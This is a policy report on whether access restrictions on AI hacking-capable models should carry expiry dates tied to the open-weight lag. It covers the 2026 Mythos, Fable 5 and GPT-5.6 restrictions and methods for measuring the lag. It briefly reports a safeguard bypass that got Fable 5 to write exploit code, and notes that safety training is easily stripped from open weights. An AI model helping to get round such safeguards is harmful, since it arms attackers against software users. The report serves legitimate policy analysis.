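# Setting Expiry Dates for AI Access Restrictions from the Open-Weight Lag

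## Why would a restriction on an AI model need an expiry date?

An access restriction on an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a limit that a government or developer sets on who may use the model or what they may use it for. Such limits are set when a model has a skill that could do serious harm if misused. In 2026 that skill was usually hacking. The strongest new models could find flaws in software and write working attacks on them, which helps both the people who repair computer networks and the people who break into them. Restrictions are meant to let the repairers use the skill while keeping it from the attackers.

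Keeping a capability from attackers by restricting an AI model gets harder over time, because other developers catch up and some of them publish their models for anyone to download. Once a downloadable model can do what the restricted one does, an attacker no longer needs the restricted one. The open-weight lag is the time between the first closed model to reach a level of capability and the first downloadable model to reach it. This lag is only months long, which raises the question of whether a restriction should have an end date from the day it begins, and whether the lag could be used to set that date.

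### Hosted and open-weight models

A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) defines these as the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model, so controlling a model means controlling copies of its file.

The developer of a hosted model keeps the model file on its own or rented servers. Users reach the model through an app or their own software and get back only its answers. Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can ask users who they are, watch for misuse, refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. It can also repair a weak safeguard for every user at once, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of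 the evidence on AI risk. Some users still find ways around hosted safeguards, and monitoring exposes honest users' prompts to the developer. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) weighs this exposure against the gain in control.

Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify it, and nobody can recall it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the provider's options for monitoring, blocking and withdrawal are then "lost permanently". A developer can train a model to decline harmful requests before publishing it, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. Bengio and colleagues write that download sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can post it elsewhere.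 Licence terms are a weak substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military has used Meta's open-weight models, whose licence forbids such use.

Many people loosely call these models "open source", though most of their developers don't release the training data and code. The weights are what matters for an access restriction, because they are enough to run and modify the model.

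Honest users can also benefit from a model that cannot be withdrawn. According to AISI, the benefits of open weights include users being able to keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a particular task and build on something that no provider can change or discontinue.

### Staged release, vetted access and government orders

In a staged release, a developer gives progressively larger groups access to a hosted model. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, to about 50 organisations that build or defend important software. This creates a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have a capability before it is generally available. Anthropic admitted another 150 organisations in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150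 more organizations* (2026). A week later it released a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports. The original announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), contains no end date and makes wider use of such models depend on progress with safeguards.

Vetted access is granted user by user. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, applicants prove their identity, describe their security work and, with some exemptions, let the company retain their data. An organisation can enrol up to 75 people for authorised attack testing, and up to 25 for testing systems such as power grids. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a breach of its policies. Vetting can also determine what the model will do for a user. In a demonstration in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber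 with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the ordinary version refused to write an attack on a published software flaw. The version for vetted defenders wrote the attack but would not run it on a live target, and the most permissive version ran it against a test system. Vetting can continue for as long as the model is in service, whereas a staged release is supposed to end in general availability. OpenAI does expect to admit more people as its checks improve.

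A government order is legally binding, so the developer cannot relax it on its own judgement. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to shut foreign nationals out of two models. A staged release can resemble a government order when the government vets the customers. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) describes how OpenAI, at the Trump administration's request, limited a new model to customers the administration had approved, and said it expected broader availability within weeks.

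Government orders probably need an expiry date most. A developer loses sales when it turns customers away, so it always has a reason to loosen its own limits. But an official who lifts an order gains little and may be blamed for the next attack.

### Why the useful life of a restriction has a limit

The argument for an end date runs through four steps, and each of them depends on questions of fact.

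1. A restriction protects people by keeping a dangerous capability scarce. (How much security does the delay buy?)
2. After a lag, an open-weight model supplies the same capability to anyone who downloads it. (How long is the lag, is it different for dangerous capabilities, and how well can anyone forecast it?)
3. From then on the restriction costs legitimate users more than it costs attackers. (What do attackers still lose, and what happened when export controls covered goods that buyers could get elsewhere?)
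4. The lag therefore sets a limit on the restriction's useful life. (Do real restrictions last long enough to reach the limit, can a government turn it into a date, and do rules with end dates in fact end?)

Commey observes that withholding a model delays only those who cannot get a comparable one another way. A state agency or a rich criminal group may steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, or "distil" the hosted model, which means training a copy on its answers. A volunteer who maintains free software usually can do none of these things. A restriction may therefore delay some defenders longer than the most dangerous attackers. Even where it does delay attackers, the protection comes from what defenders do in the meantime. If they repair nothing, the same attacks arrive later and do the same damage. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this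 interval an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Open-weight models are expected to catch up because the cost of matching any fixed level of performance drops quickly once somebody has reached it, even though building the most advanced model gets more expensive each year. Toner contrasts this with nuclear weapons, for which the required material and equipment have not shrunk in the same way and governments can still track them. To keep a fixed AI capability scarce forever, a government would have to monitor a growing number of people with increasingly ordinary computers. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had earlier made the related point, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, and that it obstructs good uses along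 with bad ones. Anthropic justified the urgency of its defender programme by predicting that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

We need to define "the same capability" before we can say when the lag is over. Replication occurs when an open-weight model first reaches the restricted model's level on stated tests. An open-weight model might match the restricted one at spotting flaws in code but remain far worse at breaking into a network unaided. Commey therefore defines an adequate substitute separately for each capability, so one restricted model can have several replication dates.

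The claim most open to dispute is that a restriction mainly harms law-abiding customers once an open-weight model matches the restricted one. An attacker can then download the equivalent and loses almost nothing from the restriction, while law-abiding customers still lose the convenience and support of the hosted product. Some of them will also download the equivalent, which moves their work to models that no provider monitors. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reported that the American restrictions of that summer were increasing business interest in open alternatives.

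In Commey's formula for the attacker's side, making a model available adds q(1 − a) to a group's expected capability, where q is how useful the model is to that group and a is the probability that its members already have an adequate substitute. The addition approaches zero as a approaches 1, and a is presumably close to 1 for well-equipped attackers once the model has been replicated. It may be lower for casual wrongdoers, since someone who would misuse a chatbot in a web browser may never rent the hardware to run a large downloaded model. Lifting the restriction could therefore still add to petty misuse. Commey also counts irreversible losses among the reasons for holding back. This is a much stronger objection to publishing weights than to reopening a hosted model, which the provider can still monitor and can close again.

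The lag therefore sets an upper limit on how long a restriction is useful, subject to the doubt about casual misuse. That period is shorter if attackers have quicker routes to the capability or defenders finish their repairs early. The argument applies only to restrictions on a fixed capability. Toner exempts measures aimed at the moving frontier, such as limits on how many actors can build the largest computing clusters. She also values keeping new frontier models private for a time, because this lengthens the buffer, though she warns that the buffer may still be too short.

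### Expiry date, review date and trigger

Legislators have long put end dates on emergency powers. From 1689 the English, later British, Parliament passed a series of acts suspending habeas corpus, the right of prisoners to have a court examine their detention. Every act had an expiry date, and until 1777 they lasted five months on average, according to Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament*. Such a provision, now called a sunset clause, ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. The UK government's *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* describe it as making legislation "cease to have effect at a particular point in time". The sunset period runs from the start of the restriction to its automatic expiry.

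A review date requires somebody to examine by a certain day whether a rule is working, but the rule stays in force until somebody decides to end it. Welsh law allows ministers to put a review date, an expiry date, or both into secondary legislation. The relevant section, *Inclusion of sunset provisions and review provisions in subordinate legislation*, also lets them require the reviewer to consider whether the rule's objectives remain appropriate and whether they could be achieved another way. For an AI restriction, the obvious question is whether the capability is still scarce.

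A trigger is an observed event that ends or reopens a restriction whatever the calendar says. Replication is the natural candidate.

In a hypothetical case, on 1 January 2027 a company releases a hosted model that is the first to reach a certain level of hacking skill. On 1 March the government limits it to approved users. Officials guess that an open-weight model will match it on 1 September, a lag of eight months. If they set the restriction to expire that day, the sunset period is six months, because the restriction began two months after the model's release. They could instead order a review on 1 June, or include a trigger that ends the restriction as soon as an open-weight model passes the same tests. The table compares the results of each provision, used alone, under three ways their guess could be wrong.

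| Provision | Open-weight match on 10 July | Open-weight match on 15 December | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry on 1 September | Restriction runs 53 days past the match | Restriction ends 105 days before the match, unless renewed | Restriction ends on 1 September, unless renewed |
| Review on 1 June | Reviewer finds no match; restriction continues with no further duty to look | Same | Same |
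| Trigger on a match | Restriction ends on 10 July, if someone tests the new model that day | Restriction ends on 15 December, on the same condition | Restriction never ends |

With an expiry date, each day of error in the forecast is a day of needless restriction or lost protection. A trigger needs no forecast, but it does need a trusted body to keep testing new open-weight models and announce the result. With a review, the outcome depends on when the reviewer acts and whether they are willing to make a hard decision.

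Commey similarly distinguishes the date from the event. In one policy the paper compares, a developer gives selected defenders a head start and publishes the model at a scheduled time τ, while attackers obtain a substitute at a random time T_S. The head start is useful only if the defenders have their protection in place at a time T_P that is earlier than both, or T_P < min(T_S, τ). In the invented case, defenders who planned around 1 September and finished on 1 August would have met the official deadline, but they would have been 22 days late if a match had appeared on 10 July.

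Drafters can combine the provisions. An order might expire on 1 September, end sooner if an open-weight model passes the tests, and require officials to publish a review in August before any renewal. Expiry can be automatic or depend on a vote of the legislature, according to *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, published by the Westminster Foundation for Democracy. The study says sunset clauses are effective safeguards only with good drafting and a substantive review. If an official can renew an order with a signature and no fresh evidence, its expiry date does little more than a review date would.

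## What restrictions were imposed in 2026, and how did they end?

None of the main access restrictions of 2026 began with an expiry date. The US government was behind two of them, on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both ended within three weeks, after the companies talked to officials and made changes. Anthropic's own limit on its strongest hacking models lasted much longer and was still in place in late 2026. No official or company cited replication by an open-weight model as the reason for lifting a limit.

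| Restriction | Legal force | Start | End condition at the start | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, for Project Glasswing partners only | Company decision | 7 April | Progress with safeguards | Public got a safeguarded successor on 9 June; vetting continues for the less guarded versions |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, closed to foreign nationals | Export-control order | 12 June | None ("until further notice") | Commerce Department relaxed the order on 26 June and withdrew it on 30 June, after 18 days |
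| GPT-5.6, for about 20 approved companies only | Government request | 26 June | General release "in the coming weeks" | General release on 9 July, after 13 days |
| Government access to new models before release | Voluntary framework | Ordered 2 June, shown to companies 4 August | Up to 30 days for each model | Text still unpublished in October |

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and kept it from the public. The company said the model was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare. The software developer Willison (2026) relayed this reason the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic set this limit itself, so it could change the terms when it liked.

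The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the time the programme expanded in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. The roughly 150 new partners came from more than 15 countries, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

On 9 June, 63 days after the first announcement, Anthropic released its next model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of hacking. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. Anthropic left a margin for error by setting the classifiers to block many harmless requests too.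 The public therefore got most of the new model's abilities, but not the hacking skill that had caused the restriction.

### The order of 12 June

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbade Anthropic to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the letter, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and imposed the licence requirement "until further notice". The order therefore had no end date, and the only formal remedy in the letter was to apply for a licence.

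Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide. American defenders therefore lost Mythos 5 too.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach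 military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second matches the reason in the letter. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared such users could deploy the models.

Both grounds are open to challenge. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies since 2009 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Someone who uses a hosted model receives answers but not the weights, so Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat such use as a release of technology. The essay also notes that Lutnick used a rule about particular countries to block foreigners from every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the order a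 week later.

A report from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, prompted the order. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the attack code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

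If Anthropic's tests are right, an open-weight model could already do everything the Amazon researchers had shown before the order began. A trigger tied to that behaviour would have ended the order on its first day. But officials may have been worried about the restricted model's other hacking skills, which a better bypass might have unlocked. No open-weight model is known to have had those skills in June; Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 later. Anthropic also ran the tests itself, and it badly wanted its product back. Officials and Anthropic could each have claimed to be applying a replication trigger correctly, because nobody had agreed beforehand which capability the order was meant to keep scarce.

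### Anthropic's complaint about notice and process

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to how it was made. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday without details of the security concern, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Before the launch, US and British government testers and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills at once. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every narrow bypass, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new releases.

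Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order met none of those principles. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration blamed the company, saying that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

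Some of the complaint concerned steps that the law may have required Commerce to take. On 18 June the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked the department whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817 before treating the models as an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). So no other agency had to examine the order when it began, and because it had no expiry date, nobody had to justify keeping it by any set date.

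### How the order ended

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, and the permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 stayed blocked. Axios, which saw the letter, reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it returned only to a short list of known users, who are much easier to supervise than the general public.

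The original letter set no condition for lifting the order, but officials gave Anthropic one in conversation. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that officials promised to lift the restrictions once the company had dealt with the government's security concerns. Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

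On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three promises Anthropic made in the settlement: to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick warned that the department could bring the restrictions back if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The order ended through negotiation, and the most visible concession was a new safeguard. Lutnick did not explain what had persuaded him, so it is hard to tell whether the classifier or the promises mattered more.

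Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, but the withdrawal did not immediately restore Mythos 5 to everyone who had used Mythos models. Wingrove and Metz counted about 200 firms with access to Mythos in early June. As of its 30 June announcement, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations that the government had approved. It was still coordinating with officials about access for its other US and foreign partners, even though exporting the model no longer required a licence. An expiry date in the June letter would have ended the legal requirement for a licence, but not necessarily this informal arrangement.

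### The staging of GPT-5.6

The government restricted OpenAI's next model by request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology policy, had asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. The offices cited security concerns, and the administration was still working out how to test new models. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI could legally refuse, but Anthropic's two best models were offline at the time, which must have made refusal look risky.

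OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman had told employees the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) promised general release "in the coming weeks" but set no date. The company called the limit a short-term step and objected to making it the long-term default, partly because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders.

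OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes Altman as saying the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration. Customers no longer need government approval to use the model. According to a current OpenAI help page, free users get the smallest version, Luna, by default, and paying subscribers can use the strongest, Sol.

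The preview also made Anthropic's capability less scarce. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. A rival had therefore come close to the restricted model on at least one relevant test 80 days after Anthropic announced it. The government could ask for limits on Sol too because it is a hosted model, but it could not do this with an open-weight rival.

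Both government restrictions ended long before the open-weight lag, which is measured in months, could have passed. Expiry dates based on the lag would therefore have mattered only if the talks had failed. To put pressure on an emergency order like the one of 12 June, an expiry date would have to fall within a few weeks. Officials would need to base that date on something other than the lag, such as the time it takes to build and test a new safeguard.

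### The 30-day framework

The administration had begun planning a more regular process before either dispute. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking ability passes a threshold on a classified test. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.

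The executive order's 30-day limit applies to the period before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer selects together with the government. Press accounts such as Forlini (2026), *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describe it as the period before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves. The staged release of GPT-5.6 took place during a partner stage of this kind, so a similar restriction could last for months without exceeding the 30-day limit.

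The length of the window also doesn't seem to be based on any estimate of how fast competitors catch up. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House postponed the signing over worries that the draft would harm American competitiveness, and the final version allowed 30 days.

The executive order also bars using its framework section to create a mandatory licence for new models. But ten days after the order was signed, Commerce imposed a licence requirement using its separate powers under export law. Another clause in the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so a company that follows the voluntary process could still receive a letter like the one Anthropic received.

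Officials showed the framework to companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the review, developers are to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log who uses it. The framework excludes open models and expressly does not restrict them after release. It therefore does not help officials find out when an open-weight model has matched one they are holding back. They would need to know this to set a trigger for ending a restriction or to judge whether the restriction was still useful.

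The White House chose not to publish the framework's text. In September, Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that officials were still working with companies on implementing it, and that people involved did not know how to define a covered model. On 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. The executive order does not give the framework itself an end date.

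### Who can use Mythos-class models now

Anthropic still vets the users of its Mythos models. The latest, Claude Mythos 5.2, is open to approved organisations in cyber defence and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Organisations apply through Anthropic's own verification programmes, and the company's description of the process no longer mentions a government list. The same underlying model, with stronger safeguards, is on general sale to individuals and businesses, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

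Vetting began in April and has continued through four versions of Mythos. It is the only one of these restrictions that has lasted long enough for the open-weight lag to matter. Fable probably explains why Anthropic has kept vetting in place, even though a developer has more reason than an official to loosen its limits. Anthropic can use Fable to sell nearly everything the model does to nearly everyone, so restricting the rest costs it relatively little.

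Anthropic still justifies the policy by the danger of making models "as capable as Mythos Preview" generally available. That is a fixed level of capability, set in April, so the argument from the lag applies to it. But the restriction now also depends on the safeguards that keep unvetted customers from using the hacking skills of Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic's ordinary range. In the company's own cybersecurity tests, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, which is available only to vetted customers. It also did better at rediscovering known software flaws, with 81.3% against 78.3%. An expiry date that applied only to Mythos 5.1 would therefore change little. To release the capability, it would also have to cover the safeguards on every later model with the same skill.

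## How is the open-weight lag measured, and how long is it?

In 2026, most estimates of the open-weight lag in general capability fell between two and eight months. The people making these estimates mostly agree about which models are good, but they disagree about which tests to trust, how close a score must come to count as a match, and which dates mark the start and end of the lag.

The formula itself is simple. For a score s on some test, let T_closed(s) be the first date on which a closed model scored at least s, and T_open(s) the first date on which an open-weight model did. The lag at that score is

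L(s) = T_open(s) − T_closed(s).

Every score has its own lag, so anyone who quotes a single number has either averaged many lags or picked one.

### Matching on a composite index

A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, stays useful for a few years at most because the best models soon get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, which can compare even models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI uses this approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

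The statistics come from exam design, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. A model with a capability of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. At 150 it should score 72% and 59%. Epoch fits all these values at once to the scores it has collected, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The points mean nothing on their own, but when Epoch AI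 launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of software task a model could complete.

Epoch AI plots the best closed and best open scores over time and measures the lag as the horizontal distance between the two lines, which is the time open models take to match a given closed score. In October 2025, it found an average lag of 3.5 months across the range of scores, which it rounded to three in its headline. The 90% confidence interval was 1.1 to 5.3 months. The vertical distance, which is the difference in scores on a given date, averaged 7 points.

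In May 2026 Epoch AI instead measured the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points. The October average weights every score equally, while the May average weights every day equally, so the increase from three months to four is only weak evidence that the lag grew.

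The result depends heavily on how Epoch defines "significantly." Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of its data and treats the open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The 5% rule also makes it easier for an open model to count as having caught up when its score is less certain. An official deciding whether an open-weight model has replicated a restricted one should probably start from the six-month figure.

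The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes two composite measures. One of them, the Intelligence Index, is a weighted average of nine tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the lag formula to this index in June, using only the 23 open models (out of 324) that had beaten every earlier open model. The lag was 9.8 months for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The best open model in June, GLM-5.2, matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months before it.

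The company's other measure, the Progress Index, is an item response estimate like Epoch's, as Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* explains.

### How the gap moves between releases

The most recent estimates, from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), use the Progress Index. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337. The first publicly available closed model to score that high was Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it was published. By 3 December no open model had beaten it, so the gap had grown by 29 days to 93, although neither model had changed.

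This running gap can be written as G(t) = t − T_closed(s*), where s* is the best open score on day t. It grows by one day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops, sometimes sharply. Moonshot's previous flagship, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out. If that happened at the end of July, as planned, and K3 still led the open models on 3 November, the gap had grown to about 190 days by then. On 4 November it fell to 64 days.

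An average over days is therefore longer than an average over releases. If each new open leader is L days behind when it comes out, and a new one comes out every R days, the gap averaged over days is L + R/2. With a lag of 64 days and a new leader every 100 days, that would be 114 days. This accounts for part of the difference between Epoch's four months and some of Raschka's shorter figures.

The gap in days also doesn't measure how far the closed models have advanced since. Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December with a score of 368, but Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been 93 days behind whether Fable 5.2 had scored 340 or 500.

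Raschka also gives a longer lag for American open-weight models. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days before Ergo's weights came out on 1 December. An attacker can download a Chinese model as easily as an American one, so the shorter Chinese lag is the relevant figure for an access restriction.

### Thresholds on a single benchmark

An analyst can also measure the lag with a single benchmark instead of an index. They set thresholds on the benchmark, say every five percentage points, and measure the time from when the first closed model passes each threshold to when the first open-weight model does. This method is easy to check, and the analyst can choose a benchmark that tests the particular skill a restriction is meant to keep scarce.

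Whether an open-weight model appears to have caught up with a closed one can depend on the benchmark. CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department centre that also tested Anthropic's safeguards, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released eleven weeks earlier. DeepSeek's model scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 92% for Anthropic's. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and Anthropic's 60%. By these scores, DeepSeek's model had caught up in mathematics within eleven weeks but was still well behind in this kind of programming. The mathematics result is weak evidence that the models are equal, however, because strong models all score close to 100% on those problems.

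Lag estimates from tests of practical work also vary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of how well models understand photographs of furniture assembly. *Archi* (2026) describes an AI assistant for staff of the CMS experiment, a particle detector at CERN. The assistant's best open-weight version matched GPT-5.3, which was about four months old.

### Comparing task lengths

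METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of task that an AI agent can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

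A ratio of time horizons can be converted into a lag. If the best closed model's horizon is r times the best open model's, and closed models double their horizon every d months, the lag is

L = d × log₂ r.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months from METR's data. Closed models doubled their horizon every 5.5 months, so that lag means they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could. Mozilla also put the gap on Epoch's index at 5 points on 1 September. By Epoch's rule of thumb, that is a ratio of about 2, so the two measures roughly agree.

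Mozilla's estimate probably rests on few recent open models. METR added Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and its list of updates up to May 2026 has no later open-weight model. METR also warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the method is weakest for the most capable models, the ones governments are likely to restrict.

### Looking back from the open model, or forward from the closed one

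Raschka and yaroslavvb start with an open-weight model and measure how much earlier a closed model reached the same score. Setting an expiry date requires starting with the closed model and estimating how long an open-weight model will take to match it. The two methods give different lags even for past models, where no forecasting is needed.

A new open leader often passes several closed models at once. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of Fable 5.1 after 64 days. It also outscored Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, 148 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka's method implies this, because Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach 337. If no other open model had passed Fable 5 sooner, this one release ended two lags, one of 64 days and one of 148. Looking back from the open model's own score always gives the shortest lag that a release ends, because closed models reached the lower scores earlier.

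A similar problem arises when an open model's score falls between those of two closed models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) placed Kimi K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro on a preliminary ECI score. K3 was 5.3 months behind GPT-5.3-Codex and 4.4 months behind the newer GPT-5.4 Pro. Since K3 had matched only GPT-5.3-Codex, 5.3 months is the better guide to how long restricting such a model would have kept its capability scarce.

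*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) starts from landmark closed models and measures how long open models took to catch up. OpenAI's o1-preview began the period of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An update of the open model DeepSeek R1 caught up with it 8.5 months later. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. yaroslavvb gives a much shorter lag for GLM-5.2, 3.4 months. The two analyses use different tests, but the choice of closed model also matters. yaroslavvb compares GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, the latest closed model it had matched, while Cloutier and colleagues compare it with GPT-5.2, an older one it had overtaken.

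Cloutier and colleagues admit that choosing the leading model at any moment is subjective. Their choices determine the result here, since a lag measured from a big advance will tend to be longer than one measured from a minor update.

### Levels that no open-weight model has reached

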